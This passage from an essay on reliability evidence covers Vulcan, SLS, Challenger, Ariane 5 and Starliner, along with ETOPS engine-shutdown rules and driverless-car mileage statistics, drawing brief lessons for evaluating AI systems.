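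It was the first total loss in ULA's 20-year history (Smith, 2026, *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*). Vulcan has now delivered its payload on four of five flights, but only the first and third went as planned. It has never had two clean flights in a row. If the Space Force had counted the broken nozzle as a failure in 2024, Vulcan would not have met even the two-flight requirement.

The Vulcan case is evidence against the idea that inspection can replace most of a flight record. Years of reviews and audits did not prevent the first nozzle failure, and the diagnosis that followed did not prevent the second. Requiring more flights would have helped, since on the six-flight route both the second nozzle failure and the loss of the Amazon satellites would have come before certification. But at the pace of its first five flights, Vulcan would have needed about nine years to reach 14, and the Space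 Force wanted a second supplier alongside SpaceX well before that.

Certification also left the Space Force free to stop using Vulcan. It had stopped its own launches nine months before the November failure, so it lost no satellites. A commercial customer bore the loss, on a launch meant partly to show that Vulcan was ready for military payloads again. Monitoring the rocket after certification gave the Space Force some of the protection that requiring more flights beforehand would have given.

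As is normal, ULA is leading the investigation under the supervision of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve the final report. GAO found in a 2023 audit that the FAA had let companies investigate their own mishaps in every case where it was the lead agency, and had never evaluated how well this worked. The FAA also concentrates on protecting the public on the ground and does not certify rockets the way it certifies aircraft. The Space Force therefore will not learn from the FAA's approval whether Vulcan is reliable enough for a critical satellite.

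### The Space Launch System: a crew on the second flight

NASA accepted an even shorter record for its own Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). The rocket first flew in November 2022 on Artemis I, with nobody aboard, and NASA assigned four astronauts to the second flight, Artemis II. Under the table for purchased launches, a single success could have put SLS in the medium-risk category at best, so it could not have carried Europa Clipper.

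The comparison is a little unfair because the table covers uncrewed payloads on commercial rockets, and NASA knows only what the contract entitles it to see about those rockets. NASA managed the design of SLS itself, put it through human-rating and gave the crew an escape system. SLS is therefore the most extreme case of exchanging flights for inspection, with the fewest flights and probably the most inspection.

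Preparations for Artemis II showed a drawback of flying so rarely. Hydrogen leaks, which had also disrupted preparations for Artemis I, cut short a fuelling rehearsal in early 2026. Workers replaced the seals, but then helium stopped flowing in the upper stage, which also resembled an earlier problem. NASA had to return the rocket to its assembly building and give up a March launch. Administrator Jared Isaacman blamed the gap of more than three years between flights, according to The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026). A flight count doesn't account for such gaps, during which people forget procedures and experienced staff leave.

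In April 2026 Artemis II took its crew around the Moon and safely home, but this adds only one success to the rocket's record. A rocket that failed one launch in five would still have a 64% chance of succeeding on both of its first two flights.

NASA had meanwhile decided to stop redesigning the rocket. It had planned to fly the first version, Block 1, three times, then switch to a more powerful upper stage on Artemis IV and add new boosters later. In February, Isaacman announced that NASA would stay with a "near Block 1" design. He argued that changing the configuration would make the low flight rate even worse, and he did not want to turn every rocket "into a work of art". NASA now aimed to launch about every ten months. Associate Administrator Amit Kshatriya gave a reason closer to the case for requiring a set number of flights. He complained in the announcement by NASA (2026) that altering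 the rocket every few missions left "too much learning" unused, and said NASA wanted to fly the landing missions with as similar a configuration as possible.

NASA also made the steps between missions smaller. Artemis III was originally meant to attempt the first landing, but the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that this plan involved too many new things at once. NASA moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028 and made Artemis III a 2027 test in Earth orbit, where the crew's capsule would practise meeting and docking with one or both of the commercial landers.

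However, NASA cannot keep the configuration entirely unchanged. The Block 1 upper stage is based on one from the Delta IV rocket, which is out of production, and NASA has none left to convert after the third. When NASA announced the change, The Space Review named a version of Centaur, the Atlas V's upper stage, as the most likely replacement. Centaur has a long flight record, but engineers would have to design new connections to SLS and recalculate the loads on the whole vehicle in under two years. Artemis IV would then carry astronauts on a combination of stages that might never have flown before. This combination might not count as a new configuration under NASA's definition for purchased rockets, which excludes stages used only to escape from orbit, because the upper stage's main job is to send the crew out of Earth orbit.

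## The Shuttle, Ariane 5 and Starliner: flight records that misled

NASA took a bigger risk with the Space Shuttle than with SLS, because it put astronauts on the Shuttle's first flight, in April 1981. The Shuttle brought every crew home from its first 24 missions. On the 25th mission, in January 1986, Challenger broke apart soon after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

Good records also preceded two other failures. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight because of guidance software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule, launched by the reliable Atlas V rocket, briefly could not be fully controlled near the space station with two astronauts aboard. All three records were genuine, but in each case at least one condition for relying on the record did not hold.

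### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters made of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings in every joint between segments kept the burning gas inside, the second as a backup to the first. A layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

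The first sign of trouble came in 1977, when engineers tested a booster case by filling it with water under pressure. The metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, loosening their grip on the rings, although the design analysis had predicted the opposite movement. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and the basic design did not change.

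On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The reviews before the third flight did not discuss it. After the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers found erosion in two joints, and this time Thiokol analysed the problem. It calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. Based on that 5% margin, NASA called the erosion acceptable and kept flying.

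In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Only the backup ring, which also eroded, held the gas in. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or justified before each launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Before Challenger's last flight, someone mistakenly marked the problem as closed, so the launch review did not consider it as an open constraint.

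NASA's own procedures caused some of the damage. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the two rings. A higher pressure made the check more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas then shot through the holes onto the rings. Only one of the first nine flights, which were checked at lower pressures, had damage in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch for the tenth flight, more than half of the flights had such damage. On a strict reading, the first nine successes belonged to a different configuration, but NASA did not restart the count.

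The seals worked less well in the cold. In January 1985 a Shuttle lifted off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch so far. Soot got past the first ring in two joints between segments, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. The ring kept contact at 100°F but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real booster, the joint opens within a fraction of a second after ignition.

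When Challenger launched on 28 January 1986, its joints were at 31°F (−1°C). Thiokol had advised in writing against launching below 53°F, but its managers reversed that advice over their engineers' continuing objections. According to the commission, the people who made the final decision didn't know about this dispute or the recent trouble with the seals.

The night before, managers had looked at how seal damage related to temperature, but they considered only the flights with damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and no pattern stood out. The commission also included the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been well under 1%. NASA already had the data and could have made this comparison in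 a few minutes.

The arithmetic assumes that somebody notices the failures, and that assumption failed first. Engineers inspected the recovered boosters and measured the damage, but each of these flights still counted as a success in the mission tally. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". The arithmetic also assumes that operating conditions stay the same, but Challenger's joints were 22°F colder than those on any earlier flight.

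Ground tests had also been misleading. Between 1978 and 1980, Thiokol fired three full-size test motors at 40°F to 49°F, and none had seal damage. But the motors were fired on their sides, nobody had required the qualification motors to match the flight configuration, and the putty and leak check later changed. A cold firing of the final configuration would have been much more likely to expose the fault.

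### Feynman's argument

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

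Feynman objected above all to the use of earlier flights as evidence that the seals were safe. The designers had not intended the rings to erode, so any erosion meant that the joint was doing something its engineers did not understand. The damage also varied from flight to flight, and because nobody could explain why, nobody could rule out much deeper erosion on the next flight. Feynman compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

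Officials had claimed "a safety factor of three" because the deepest ring erosion on an earlier flight was only a third of the depth that would cause a ring to fail. Feynman answered that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built to carry, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Engineers add a safety factor to cover loads and flaws they cannot foresee, so they cannot also use it to excuse damage under normal conditions.

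The comparison with roulette is a little too harsh. A roulette player knows the odds, but NASA did not, so each safe return with a damaged ring was some evidence, though weak, that a Shuttle could survive such damage. Seven flights before Challenger had damage in the joints between segments, and all seven returned safely. Like Falcon 9's seven flights, that record is compatible with a disaster on one flight in three.

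Feynman also found that standards had slipped for the Shuttle's main engines, where cracks kept appearing in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. Under Federal Aviation Administration practice, a crack counts as a failure, and engineers may certify an engine for only half the time that two samples have run without a crack. NASA had started from a similar rule. It later allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which engineers had already found cracks. It also argued that only a broken blade was a failure, since inspectors could find and replace cracked ones between flights. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. The argument about inspection may have been sound, but the new definition turned a record with many failures into a perfect one, though the blades had not changed.

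Feynman also showed how to estimate risk from anomalies. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, with only three of the failures in the second half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Since each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, that is a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. For the boosters, Feynman started with other solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early design errors, he estimated that a mature rocket might fail once in 50 flights. Special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but the Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. These estimates are rough, but they rest on far more data than 24 launches could supply.

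### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA used three decades of flight experience to work out how dangerous the early flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) describes how NASA applied the latest risk model to the Shuttle as it stood at each major milestone. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the results with earlier predictions, including the Wiggins and Weatherwax analyses. The last column below gives the chance that a Shuttle at each level of risk would complete 24 flights without a loss.

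| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 straight successes |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 97.6% to 99.8% |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | about 1 in 100 | 79% |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 50% |
| Hamlin's reconstruction for the first flight | 1 in 12 | 12% |

The 24 successes were therefore almost no help in deciding between the engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk of failure, which differed by a factor of a thousand. Even if the risk had been 1 in 12 on each flight, there would have been about a one in eight chance of 24 successes in a row.

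Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. It then fell in steps, mostly after the accidents. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. They also estimate that the real risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted, because the analysis would have missed some dangers and underrated others. NASA's limit of 1 in 270 for commercial crews also rests on calculation, so the same errors could affect it.

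Benjamin and colleagues find that in several rocket families, the total risk typically halves after about 40 flights. At that pace, seven flights would remove about 12% of the risk. They credit the improvement to a policy of fixing each hidden flaw as soon as its cause was found. The Shuttle's seals showed repeated warning signs, but NASA kept flying without a fix, so the risk stayed high.

The reconstruction is also a model, built by people who already knew which parts had killed two crews. In a *Florida Today* interview reproduced by collectSPACE, John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager, said there was "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That is fair for the exact odds but much less convincing for the seals, because engineers had been objecting to the joint since 1977.

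Columbia was lost in 2003 in much the same way. A piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and punctured the edge of a wing, and hot gas entered through the hole when the Shuttle returned to the atmosphere. Debris had hit Shuttles on earlier flights that landed safely. The strikes had also become more common after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a federal directive. Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the total risk to the crew by about 80%. NASA kept adding to the same count of successes after the change, as it had with the leak check. Firing foam at a wing panel on the ground would have given NASA better evidence about the danger than another safe landing. A review published by SpaceRef later criticised NASA for committing to a date for resuming flights before it clearly understood the physics of foam loss.

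### Ariane 5: proven software on a new path

Ariane 5 failed on its first launch, on 4 June 1996, because of a fault in its inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. The engines and boosters worked normally. The rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, with practically the same software as on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructed the accident from flight data, the software and the two units, which searchers recovered near the launch pad.

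The error arose in a routine that aligns the unit's sensors before launch. After liftoff the routine serves no purpose, but it kept running for about 40 seconds. Engineers had arranged this for earlier Ariane rockets more than ten years before, so that a late pause in the countdown would not force them to repeat an alignment lasting at least 45 minutes. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. The failure then unfolded in five steps:

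1. As the rocket gained horizontal speed, a number in the alignment routine called the horizontal bias grew too large.
2. The software tried to convert this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The conversion failed about 37 seconds after the start of the engine ignition sequence.
3. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error. The standby unit shut down first and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason.
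4. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data. The rocket's main computer treated these as flight data and steered to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The nozzles swung as far as they could, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias could not reach the limit during those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster.

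Ariane 5 flew under different conditions from Ariane 4. The error could not occur on Ariane 4's flight path, so no number of Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the danger. The backup failed too, because it ran the same program on the same input. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which seldom strike two units at once.

A simulation on the ground would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5's inertial reference unit. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way. The supplier had never tested the unit against that flight path because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's requirements. Engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight before launch. They first planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they thought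 the units should already count as fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that the arguments were technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

The board presumed that the project had not wanted to change software that worked. This is usually sensible, and NASA asks for a frozen configuration for the same reason. But the project froze one component while changing the rocket around it. The board recommended that engineers openly state the limits of every such device, so that reviewers can compare them with the new mission. It also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods have demonstrated that it is correct, which reversed the programme's assumption at the time.

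### Starliner: a proven rocket under an unproven capsule

Atlas V had a long unbroken record by 2018, but the Starliner capsule had never been to orbit. As with Falcon 9 and Crew Dragon, the rocket's flights had not tested the thrusters, software and parachutes that the crew would need after launch.

NASA was slow to act on this difference. According to a June 2026 audit by its inspector general, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the agency was at first overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and because Starliner used parts that had flown before. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules for the test flights. It also did not use its contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it never fully analysed the failures that occurred there.

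Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), a mission clock error kept the guidance software from working out when to fire the engines to reach the right orbit. The thrusters fired far too often and used up much of the propellant, ten of them failed, and the capsule entered the wrong orbit. As with Ariane 5, a full ground simulation from countdown to orbit, with the real computers connected, would probably have caught the clock error.

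During a countdown test in August 2021, 13 of the 24 valves that feed oxidiser to the thrusters stuck shut. Boeing replaced the whole service module, which holds most of the propulsion system. In May 2022 Starliner made its second flight, again without a crew. It went largely as planned, but three thrusters failed. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, later said that the inquiries into the two uncrewed flights had often stopped at the direct cause of a fault or accepted the fault as "an unexplained anomaly", and had sometimes got even the direct cause wrong.

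Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a planned mission of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, five thrusters in the service module failed and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and ground controllers regained control, and the capsule docked. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reported that Teflon parts in the valves had bulged out of place and restricted the flow of propellant, and that unexpected heat had contributed. Helium was also leaking from the propulsion system. NASA sent the capsule home empty that September, and another thruster failed on the way down, leaving a critical system without a backup. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

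Thrusters failed on all three of Starliner's flights. Investigators found that NASA and Boeing had allowed the propulsion system to operate outside its qualified limits. The first mistake was to treat one system's record as evidence about another. By 2024 NASA had also repeated the mistake it made with the Shuttle's seals, taking the capsule's completed 2022 mission as reassurance about a fault that nobody fully understood. Before the crewed flight, Boeing could have run the thrusters on the ground with the heat and firing pattern of a real approach to the station, which would probably have exposed the valve problem.

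NASA released the investigators' report in February 2026 and classed Starliner's 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), a mishap is Type A if it costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed craft or involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight, with some exceptions. Administrator Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times the $2 million threshold. He stressed that the classification reflected the cost and what could have happened if the docking had failed, and did not equate the flight with Challenger or Columbia.

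NASA took 21 months to classify the flight this way, a delay that NASA OIG blamed on ambiguous reporting rules. Isaacman also blamed concern for the programme's reputation. The investigators concluded that NASA's goal of having two companies that could carry crews had influenced engineering decisions during and after the mission. An operating record is hard to trust when the people who decide what counts as a failure also need the programme to succeed.

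The investigators made 61 recommendations, and Isaacman promised that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it had understood and corrected the technical causes. The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry only cargo. NASA said in September that it could launch as early as December 2026, but by late October the date had moved to January 2027, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026).

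Starliner-1 will test changes meant to keep the thrusters cooler, but will not fly the final design. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reported that Boeing will finish redesigning the service module's thruster valves only after this flight. Boeing will then also install new thrusters and batteries in the crew module and modify the parachutes. NASA plans to put astronauts on the following flight, in 2028. Unless it adds another uncrewed flight, the redesigned valves will first go to orbit with people aboard. SpaceX, by contrast, had to fly its new helium tanks on uncrewed missions first. Atlas V is also nearing retirement, and after the rocket's last flight NASA intends to certify Vulcan, which failed to reach orbit in November, to carry Starliner's crews.

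## Twin-engine airliners over oceans: wider permission earned by service hours

Airliner engines run for far more hours than rocket engines, and since 1985 regulators have used their service record to decide how far from an airport a twin-engine aircraft may fly. They call the rules ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations. A twin-engine aircraft can fly on one engine, but if that one also stops, the aircraft can only glide. Over most of Europe an airport is then within reach, but over the Pacific the nearest one may be hours away.

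Regulators therefore limit the diversion time, which is how long the aircraft would need to reach a suitable airport on one engine in still air. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the idea back to 1936, when airlines flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show a landing field at least every 100 miles. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes. In 1985 the FAA let twins with a good record fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it raised that to 180 minutes. It now also grants 240 minutes in some regions, and more between named pairs of cities.

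### Two approvals for every flight

The aircraft and the airline need separate approvals, because poor maintenance can make a reliable engine unreliable. For the aircraft, the FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires 250,000 engine hours of service (125,000 flight hours for a twin), totaled across all airlines flying the same combination of airframe and engine. The FAA then looks at how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months. CustomsMobile's *Appendix K to Part 25*, a copy of the rule as it stood on 31 August 2026, has the same values.

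| Longest diversion | Highest worldwide shutdown rate, per 1,000 engine hours | Rate above which an airline must investigate | Experience an airline normally needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05, with fixes expected to bring it to 0.02 | 0.05 | 12 months with this aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 12 months of 120-minute operations |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | An existing 180-minute approval |
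| Over 240 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 24 months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240 |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) normally requires less service. Its *General Considerations* calls for 100,000 engine hours and 12 months in service for a new engine type, by which time modern engines should have reached a stable level of reliability. Both agencies will accept fewer hours if other evidence makes up for the shortfall.

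Airlines can also avoid much of the wait for approval to fly routes with diversions of up to 180 minutes. Under an "accelerated" process, an airline proves its maintenance, training and flight planning without first flying that aircraft for a year. According to the FAA, most approvals since it introduced this process have used it. The process is not available for the longest diversions. AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011) reported that Air New Zealand, the first buyer of a 330-minute option for the Boeing 777, had to fly 240-minute operations for a year before using the option.

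How far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport depends on more than engine reliability. If the cargo hold's fire suppression system lasts 195 minutes, the aircraft must stay within 180 minutes of an airport, however rarely its engines stop. Defense Daily, a trade publication, summarised an industry study from the early 2000s in which only about a quarter of diversions began with an engine problem. Half had non-technical causes, such as a sick passenger.

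### From one engine failure to two

EASA estimates the chance of losing both engines, per hour of flight, with the formula

*p* = 2 × *C* × (*T* − *t*) × *M* × *t* / *T*

*T* is the length of the flight in hours and *t* is the length of the diversion. *C* is the shutdown rate of an engine in normal cruise, which EASA takes as half the overall rate. *M* is the shutdown rate of an engine running alone at high power, which EASA takes as twice the overall rate.

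In EASA's example, engines stop at an overall rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, and a 20-hour flight is ten hours from an airport at its halfway point. The chance that either engine stops in the first ten hours is 2 × 0.000005 × 10, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that the other then stops during the diversion is 0.00002 × 10, or 1 in 5,000. Both engines would therefore stop on one flight in 50 million, or once in a billion flight hours.

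Since the formula multiplies two shutdown rates, doubling the rate makes a double failure four times as likely. On a ten-hour flight with a two-hour diversion, a rate of 0.05 gives about 8 double failures in a billion hours, and a rate of 0.02 gives about 1.3. EASA's limit for diversions of up to 180 minutes is 3 in a billion, which may be why the FAA accepts 0.05 only alongside a list of fixes.

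The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. In EASA's example, the chance of losing the second engine rises from 1 in 5,000 to 6 in 5,000, so the double failure becomes six times as likely. If one shutdown in 100 has a shared cause, it becomes 51 times as likely. (Defense Daily printed a similar calculation for a three-hour diversion, in which one shared cause in 1,000 raised the risk 1,668 times. Its figures fit one in ten. For one in 1,000, the increase is about 18 times.)

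The service record cannot establish how often engine shutdowns have a shared cause. At a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a fleet has only two or three in 250,000 engine hours. Shared causes become a greater risk than coincidence once they account for more than one shutdown in 5,000, and it would take 500 million engine hours to record 5,000 shutdowns.

Both engines do sometimes lose power from a shared cause. In March 2001 a United Airlines Boeing 767 climbing out of Hawaii briefly lost power in both engines. Five months later an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of usable fuel over the Atlantic and glided more than 100 miles to the Azores. EASA acknowledges that accidents involving engines have mostly come from shared causes, human error and engines that burst, and its one-in-a-billion figure excludes all three.

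Regulators use rules about how people work to reduce the risk that one error will affect both engines. The FAA tells airlines to avoid doing the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit, since a mechanic who fits one oil filter wrongly may fit the other wrongly too. If the airline can't avoid it, it should use two mechanics or have a second qualified person supervise, and must check the work before the aircraft flies far from an airport. Similarly, a second copy of an AI model used to guard the first may share its flaws, as Ariane 5's identical guidance units did.

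### Why shutdowns are worth counting

Nobody could test the one-in-a-billion figure by counting double failures, because that would take about three billion flight hours without one to reach 95% confidence. Boeing's twins had made more than seven million ETOPS flights by late 2011, according to a Boeing manager quoted in AIN, but those flights would have had to average about 430 hours each to add up to three billion.

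The shutdown of one engine is a precursor, an event that could lead to the disaster but usually does not. Shutdowns are common enough to count, and investigators can take the engine apart afterward. Unlike the damage to the Shuttle's seals, a shutdown also counts against the record even if the aircraft lands safely and on time.

The shutdown rate is still a rough measure. Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours is 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.042. Even a fleet with no shutdowns in that time could not show that its rate was 0.01 or lower, because a rate of 0.012 would remain possible. The FAA compares the observed average with the limit and makes no allowance for this uncertainty.

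It partly makes up for this by requiring the manufacturer to investigate why each engine stopped. The manufacturer must list every shutdown and every loss of thrust control, and normally must show that it has an effective fix for each one. It may skip the fix if it cannot find the cause, if no fix is technically feasible, or if the fleet's rate of such events is already low enough. The last exception is risky because a shutdown with a shared cause is serious even in a fleet with very few shutdowns.

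Crews can also keep a failing engine out of the shutdown rate by throttling it back to idle, as Defense Daily pointed out. The idling engine still supplies some electrical power, but running it may raise the risk of a worse failure. Mandatory reporting limits this distortion of the record. A federal rule, reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires manufacturers to report monthly on the worldwide fleet. For aircraft approved without a service record, they must also report precautionary thrust reductions, engines that restart poorly in flight, and engines that airlines remove early because of a fault. Airlines have 96 hours to tell the FAA about a shutdown or an engine that does not deliver the desired thrust.

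To build a similar record, an AI developer would need to track a type of event that happens fairly often, that everyone recognises, and that counts even when a later safeguard prevents harm.

### The Boeing 777: approval before service

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 across oceans from its first day in service, when it would have no service hours. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) allowed this, trading flights for inspection as the Space Force later did with Vulcan. Boeing ran a test programme of 1,000 flight cycles, 90 of which simulated United Airlines' operations, Norris reported from the handover of the first aircraft to United in 1995. The FAA approved the 777 for 180 minutes at entry into service.

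European regulators had said they would allow at most 120 minutes at first, and they wanted 50,000 engine hours of acceptable service before granting 180 minutes to the version with General Electric engines. Ron Woodard, who ran Boeing's airliner business, answered that the company had done everything needed for 180.

Neither the tests nor the 50,000 hours of service could have measured the shutdown rate well. If each test cycle lasted three hours, the engines ran for 6,000 hours in all, and an engine type exactly at the 0.02 limit would have had only about a one-in-nine chance of a shutdown. In 50,000 hours, the same type would average one shutdown. Both were valuable for exposing flaws that nobody had predicted, and real service has an advantage in this because some faults take time to develop. EASA estimates that an individual engine must run for 3,000 to 4,000 hours before the problems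 become apparent.

Today's rules for early approval are meant to expose such faults sooner. EASA asks for 3,000 simulated flights on a test stand, with the engine's rotors deliberately unbalanced so that it shakes about as hard as maintenance limits allow. The test includes three full-length diversions at the highest power the engine can sustain, and engineers take the engine apart afterward. The FAA also requires test flights with one engine off and other systems failing, and makes the manufacturer show that it has fixed relevant problems from its earlier aircraft. The manufacturer must keep tracking problems for at least the first 250,000 engine hours, and longer if the shutdown rate is not yet low and stable.

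Boeing's promise about the 777 seems to have held, though the evidence is indirect. The FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) set out the decision to allow the plane a limited extension to 207 minutes, and by 2011 Boeing could offer 330. Under the present rules, anything beyond 180 minutes (apart from the 207-minute extension) requires a shutdown rate of 0.01, half the rate required for the 777's first approval, unless the FAA makes an exception. However, in December 1999 a Malaysia Airlines 777 lost oil from both engines hours into a flight, and an average shutdown rate does not reveal shared faults of this kind.

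### Cutting permission back

An airline whose rate of in-flight shutdowns (IFSD) rises above the figure in the table's third column must look for shared causes or systematic errors and report to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA says it will not withdraw an approval "solely because of a high IFSD rate", since a single shutdown can push a small fleet over the figure. Five twins that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 40,000 engine hours, so one shutdown puts the airline at 0.025 per 1,000 hours, above the figure for the longest diversions. If the engines' true shutdown rate were 0.01 per 1,000 hours, this would happen about one year in three.

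The FAA's response depends on the cause. If the airline's maintenance or operations are to blame, the FAA may shorten its diversion limit. If the engine's design is to blame, the FAA can require the manufacturers to produce a plan without penalizing the airline. EASA can also act on a single serious event, even if the fleet's average is still within limits, and it can immediately revoke an approval that a manufacturer obtained without service experience. Shortening a diversion limit costs an airline much less than grounding its aircraft, which should make a regulator more willing to do it. A system that can only approve or ban lacks this option.

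ETOPS does not require a frozen configuration in NASA's sense. For each combination of airframe and engine, a document sets minimum standards for parts, maintenance and procedures, and airlines must check that even borrowed parts meet them. But manufacturers keep improving the engines, and a fix does not reset the count of service hours. The FAA will also give credit for the lower shutdown rate it expects after a fix. This is risky if engineers have misread the cause, as ULA's experience with Vulcan's nozzles showed.

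Larger changes lead to a partial reset. EASA normally asks for 50,000 engine hours for a derivative engine, half the figure for a new one, and adjusts this according to how much the derivative shares with the original design. It compares their rotating machinery, controls, pipes and cables, and connections to the aircraft. When a manufacturer uses the early route for a modified aircraft, the FAA may let it track problems only in the systems that changed, but a new engine type means tracking problems across the whole engine installation again. These rules rely on engineers being able to list what changed and work out which other parts it affects.

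## Driverless cars: counting miles for learned software that keeps changing

Engineers can list the parts they changed in a jet engine. That is much harder for a driverless car, which relies on a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. Retraining can alter millions of numbers at once, and no drawing shows which manoeuvres each one affects. Developers also keep changing the software while the cars are still building up the miles meant to show they are safe.

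### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, their 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do at least as well. In the simplest case nobody dies during the test, and the calculation is the same as for a run of flawless rocket flights, with miles in place of flights. For cars exactly as deadly as the average human driver, the chance of *n* miles without a death falls to 5% at

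*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Cars with the same fatality rate as average human drivers would cover 1.3 million miles without a death 98.6% of the time, so the record provided almost no evidence about how often autonomous cars would kill people.

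Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020 (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). In 2025 it passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even 100 million miles without a death would not rule out, at 95% confidence, a death rate about 2.7 times the human average.

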